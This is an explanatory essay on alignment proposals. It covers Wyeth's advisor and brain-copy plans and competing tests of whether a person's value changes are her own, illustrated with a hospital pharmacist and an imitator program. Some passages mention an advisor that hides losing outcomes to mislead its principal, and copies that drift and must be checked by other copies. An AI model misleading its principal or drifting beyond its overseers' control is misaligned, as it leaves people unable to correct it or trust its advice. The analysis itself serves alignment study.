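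Wyeth illustrates the rules with a bet. The principal can either take $6 or draw one of ten numbers at random and get $10 if that number wins. Only the advisor can work out which numbers win. If the advisor proves that seven do, the bet is worth at least $7 and the principal should accept. If it proves that only five do, it may be hiding that the other five lose, so the principal can count on only $5 and should take the $6. But if the other five are too hard for even the advisor to work out, it can't have hidden anything, so each of them has an even chance of winning and the bet is worth $7.50.

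Such rules might protect someone from a smarter advisor that tries to mislead her, but they don't ensure that the principal after ten rounds still has the original person's values. She decides which advice to accept only in the first round. After that the copies decide, each by its own values. If every round of imitation adds an error of 1 percentage point in total variation distance, the tenth copy can be 10 points away from her. A hospital's review panel can at least compare a new version with the first. The plan doesn't include a comparison with the original, although designers could add one.

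Wyeth himself put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 25% even if everyone carried out the plan correctly. He now doubts the plan would work as it stands, because it is hard to limit the computation available to an advisor built from a language model. He still thinks it could help theoretical work on alignment.

Wyeth's later plan, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, drops the sequence of advisors. It starts from the idea of scanning a person's brain and running a digital copy. He is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and thinks some people's copies would be almost perfectly aligned with them. Since nobody can yet make such a scan, he proposes a program that gradually learns about the person from her behaviour and data about her brain. While it learned, it would act on its best guess about her interests. Once it had captured her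 completely, it would act as a copy of her.

Brain data would make her next action much easier to predict, but the program could then just detect a choice she had already made. Wyeth therefore suggests giving it older and older brain data as training goes on, so that it has to work out how she gets from one state to the next. He would also train it from scratch rather than start with a large language model, so that a failed attempt probably wouldn't be much smarter than she is. He thinks the biggest obstacle is setting up the training so that the program has to predict only her, not the world around her.

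The interaction would continue after the copy was made. Wyeth expects a copy made at one time to drift away from its original, and says it would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals. He suspects that under most conditions a close copy would eventually stop matching her. Running the copy faster makes this worse. At 100 times normal speed, it lives through almost two years for each week of the pharmacist's life, so if she answers ten queries a week, it gets about five answers for each year of its own experience.

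Wyeth expects other copies to provide part of the control over a copy, and he doesn't describe a step at which the original approves or refuses changes in it. In the comments, he suggests copying more than ten people at first and eventually perhaps everyone, and says the decent copies would have to band together against any bad ones. He also wants designers to choose the first few groups carefully. These measures might stop a copy that had become dangerous, but they wouldn't show whether a harmless copy was still a good guide to what its original wants.

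He also mentions a much more modest use, in which the copy runs for only twenty seconds. It would predict whether the person will soon regret a step in her reasoning and, if so, warn her in time to avoid it. The copy would have no time to drift far, and she could judge for herself whether she agreed with the warnings. But a person who always followed them might never find out if one was wrong.

### Which changes are her own

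A reader told Wyeth that his own values had been different ten years earlier, so a fast copy of him would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The reader thought this endorsement was mostly a tautology, since people naturally value what they now value, and that little of it showed their earlier selves would have agreed. Wyeth answered that his past self does endorse his present one.

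They were discussing two different tests. Under *present endorsement*, a change is the person's own if she accepts it now, while under *prior endorsement* it is her own if she would have accepted it beforehand. Each of the four designs needs a test like this. A review panel must decide which updates to accept, and a hospital with a double limit must decide which version to believe when the two disagree. Anyone estimating the person without AI must decide which influences to remove, and Wyeth's copies need a standard for how they may develop.

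*Constructive Alignment* includes a version of present endorsement. At some final time, the person looks back on everything that happened and judges whether she would have preferred an available alternative. The system passes if her dissatisfaction stays below a set level. The method takes account of what she has learned, but it relies on the judgement of someone the system may have changed. For example, a pharmacist who has stopped worrying about kidney function will not regret the year's approvals.

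People can come to endorse a choice just because they made it. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected options less. According to later research it cites, this happens mostly when initial preferences are weak or uncertain. So a pharmacist who approves a borderline order because the imitator usually approves such orders may become more convinced that approval was right.

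To use prior endorsement, the hospital could ask the pharmacist in December which changes she would want the imitator to follow. She might write that it should follow new evidence and ignore habits she picks up from the imitator itself. This protects her standards from later influence, but she can't foresee every good reason she might have to change her mind. One of Wyeth's readers reported that he had freed himself from state propaganda and now disagreed sharply with his past self. That past self might well have refused the change in advance, and it would be odd to hold him to that refusal now.

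Requiring both kinds of endorsement avoids some of these errors but makes any change very hard. Carroll and colleagues considered a demanding rule of this kind for reward-maximising systems, under which an AI may do something only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could have. *Constructive Alignment* points out that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would probably often recommend it. Similarly, a hospital that required every version of the pharmacist to agree would seldom let her values change.

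Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judge a change by how it happened. They say a good assistant lets a person's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. The table compares this *acceptable process* test with the other two.

| What happened to the pharmacist | Present endorsement | Prior endorsement | Acceptable process |
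|---|---|---|---|
| A course taught her about new evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After her husband's death, she gives more weight to relieving pain | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, if she has reflected on it |
| A head injury made her less cautious | Yes, if she is unaware of the problem | No | No |
| She approves what the imitator approves, out of habit | Probably | No | No |
| The imitator's approvals made her read the trials, and she changed her mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |

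The process test gives the most sensible answers, and the last two rows show why the counterfactual person is an imperfect target. In both, she changed because of the imitator, so an estimate of her without AI would leave out both changes. But when she changed her mind after reading the trials, the imitator had only pointed her to evidence, which she judged for herself. *Constructive Alignment* similarly holds that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

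The hospital can check part of the process. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. Suppose 8% of patients with weak kidneys bleed on some dose, and the pharmacist has come to believe only 2% do. Outcomes for about 90 such patients would typically favour the true rate over hers by 100 to 1. The hospital could ask her for such estimates each year and compare them with patients' outcomes. If her estimates became less accurate while she worked with the imitator, the hospital would have a reason not to copy her new decisions, even if she stood by them.

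This check can't settle the case of her husband's death, which changed her values but not her beliefs about the drug. A record of her reasons won't always help either, because people can give sincere reasons for habits they acquired in some other way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. They propose that stakeholders negotiate the standards for each role. Those negotiating the standards for pharmacists would then have to decide whether a habit learned from a program should count the same as one learned from a colleague.
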